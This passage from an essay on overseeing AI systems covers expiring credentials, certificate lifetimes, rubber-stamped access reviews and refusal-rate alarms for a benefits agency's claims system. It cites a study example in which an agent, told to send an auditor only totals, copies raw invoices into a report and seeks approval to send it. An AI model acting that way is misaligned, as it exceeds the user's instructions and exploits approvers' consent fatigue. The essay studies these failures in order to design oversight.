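The board's refusal has no practical effect if the AI system can still reach the payment database. Software usually gains access with a credential, a digital key that identifies it. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that organisations often give AI agents keys that last too long and allow too much access. Anyone who finds such a key, perhaps in a log file, can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that a short-lived agent needs an equally short-lived credential.

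The benefits agency could issue the system a new key each day, but only while the board's permission was in force. If the permission lapsed, the system would lose access within a day without anyone having to switch it off.

Websites already rely on expiry in this way. A web certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a domain name. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers that voted supported the change, and five issuers abstained. Under the schedule in *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

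The forum chose shorter lifetimes partly because revocation is unreliable. An issuer can cancel a certificate early if someone steals its key, but the browser must check extra data, often from another company's server, to detect the cancellation. That check can slow the page or time out, and issuers do not always revoke bad certificates promptly. DigiCert, an issuer, notes that browsers often ignore revocation data. To enforce an expiry date, the browser only has to compare the date with its clock. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the key remains useful for 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 under the new one.

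The 47-day limit has no special significance. Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the change, explained in minutes published by the CA/Browser Forum (2025) that each cut to the limit brings the same kind of benefit to more certificates.

Website owners will have to renew their certificates about eight times a year. From 2029, issuers will also be able to reuse a check of who controls a domain for only ten days, and *47-Day TLS Certificates* predicts that manual checks will then be impractical. Software will instead confirm that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain. It won't check whether the site is honest, so a fraudulent shop that controls its domain can renew as easily as a bank.

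The AI system's daily key has the same limitation. The software that issues it checks that the request comes from the registered system and that the board's permission is still valid. It could renew the key 250 times a year without anyone checking whether the system decides claims well. Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key works and cut off the system once the board's permission lapses, but only the board can reassess the delegation, through its review.

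### When managers approve everything

Many companies periodically ask managers to confirm that their staff still need access to files and systems. These reviews resemble renewal decisions for thousands of small permissions, and the results are discouraging. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations was excessive, and their average estimate was 22.8 per cent. Yet in a case study they cite, reviewers revoked only 1.2 per cent.

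The two figures come from different organisations, and the larger one is an estimate. But if both were typical, each review would catch about one in 19 excessive permissions. Yearly reviews would then take more than 18 years on average to remove a given excessive permission, by the earlier formula for delay.

Managers have reasons to renew permissions. If they revoke one that someone needs, that person soon complains, but a wrong approval may go unnoticed, and everyone who approved it before shares the blame. Requiring a written reason doesn't guarantee that managers think about the decision. One expert told Baumer and colleagues about a reviewer who had filled every compulsory note with question marks.

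Better software helps only somewhat. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and found problems with the number of permissions, their technical complexity and the frequency of reviews. They then tested a new interface on 340 participants. It made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. The experiment did not measure how often managers approve without looking.

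Baumer and colleagues tested that tendency more directly. They asked 102 people, mostly students, to review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department, half of which were excessive. When no answer was preselected, participants kept 57.8 per cent of the permissions. When the software preselected "reject", they kept 51.8 per cent, but they were no more accurate overall. Two participants accepted or rejected everything, each following the preselected answer.

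Even so, participants cut the share of excessive permissions from 50 to about 22 per cent. They had a clear one-page description of everyone's job, and the task took about 22 minutes. Managers may therefore do better with fewer decisions and clearer information, although they face pressures the students did not.

Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time creates a similar problem. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without thinking. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks permission to send it to the auditor.

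Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5 per cent with the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, and 24.2 per cent when the screen also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The last improvement could be due to chance. Participants also took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

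### Thousands of small permissions

Suppose the benefits agency's AI systems hold 5,000 permissions, such as reading a tenancy register or changing an address. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 167 hours, and few people would still be paying attention after the first hundred permissions.

The agency can reduce the number of permissions without asking anyone to judge them all. Permissions that no system has used for 90 days can expire automatically, with a simple way to request them again. Low-risk permissions can renew automatically for a year at most. A manager can review the rest in groups, by task, as Baumer and colleagues recommend. The groups should show what the permissions allow in combination, because a system that can both change a claimant's bank details and release payments is more dangerous than a system that can do only one of these.

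The agency can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could add 20 permissions it knows are excessive and count how many each manager rejects. A manager who rejects five has a detection rate of about 25 per cent, and the agency could give that manager's group to someone else.

### A date for slow harm, a trigger for sudden harm

A faulty update could do serious damage long before the yearly review. The number of refusals is a good trigger for an earlier review, because the agency can count them every evening with almost no effort. The AI system refuses about 60 of the 200 claims on a normal day, and that number typically varies by six or seven by chance. If the mix of claims stayed steady, an alarm set at 90 refusals would almost never sound by accident. If an update pushed the refusal rate to 50 per cent overnight, the alarm would have a better than 90 per cent chance of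 sounding on the first day.

Now suppose the refusal rate rises evenly from 30 to 35 per cent over the year. The alarm has only about a one in ten chance of sounding, although the system refuses about 1,250 more claims than it would have at the original rate. By month nine the rate is almost four points above the baseline, and reviewers who compare a month of claims with the baseline can easily distinguish that rise from chance. They still need the caseworkers' sample to explain it, since the extra refusals would be correct if more ineligible people had started to apply.

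When the alarm sounds, the AI system should immediately lose its authority to refuse claims, and the board should investigate within two weeks. The alarm should not reset the baseline or postpone the expiry date. A year without an alarm is weak evidence for renewal.

### Cost, disruption and lost benefits

On these figures, replacing 24 caseworkers saves up to £960,000 a year before the cost of the software. The reserve costs £96,000, the two rehearsals about £38,000 and an outside evaluation perhaps £40,000. Together these take about 18 per cent of the saving. That seems reasonable when people can lose their homes because of mistakes, but the same design would be wasteful for a system that decided 20 claims a day. The saving would then be about £96,000, and the evaluation alone would use more than 40 per cent of it. For small delegations, an agency could review several similar systems together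 or rely on a review clause and short-lived keys.

An expiry date also makes planning harder for the supplier and the staff. The board can give them some notice by voting a month early. If the evidence is mixed, it can narrow the permission instead of ending it. After several good reviews, it could grant a two-year term. It should be slower to remove the date, since those reviews would have examined earlier models and earlier claims.

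A lapse may hurt claimants if the AI system does the job better than people. If the system gets 2 per cent of 200 daily claims wrong and caseworkers get 3 per cent wrong, a lapse adds two wrong decisions a day, and claimants will probably wait longer. Caputo similarly argues that government agencies lose the benefits of delegation if legislators and courts intervene too often. The board therefore needs an estimate of how much refusing renewal would harm claimants, as well as the evidence of how much renewal would harm them.

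For some tasks, it is too dangerous to let an AI's permission lapse automatically. If a hospital used AI to monitor heart patients and no longer had enough nurses to replace it, ending the permission because a board had missed a meeting could kill someone. The hospital would be safer with a review clause and a power to suspend the system once enough nurses were in place to take over. It would also need a deadline for training those nurses, because until they were ready it could not safely turn the system off, even if a review found serious faults.
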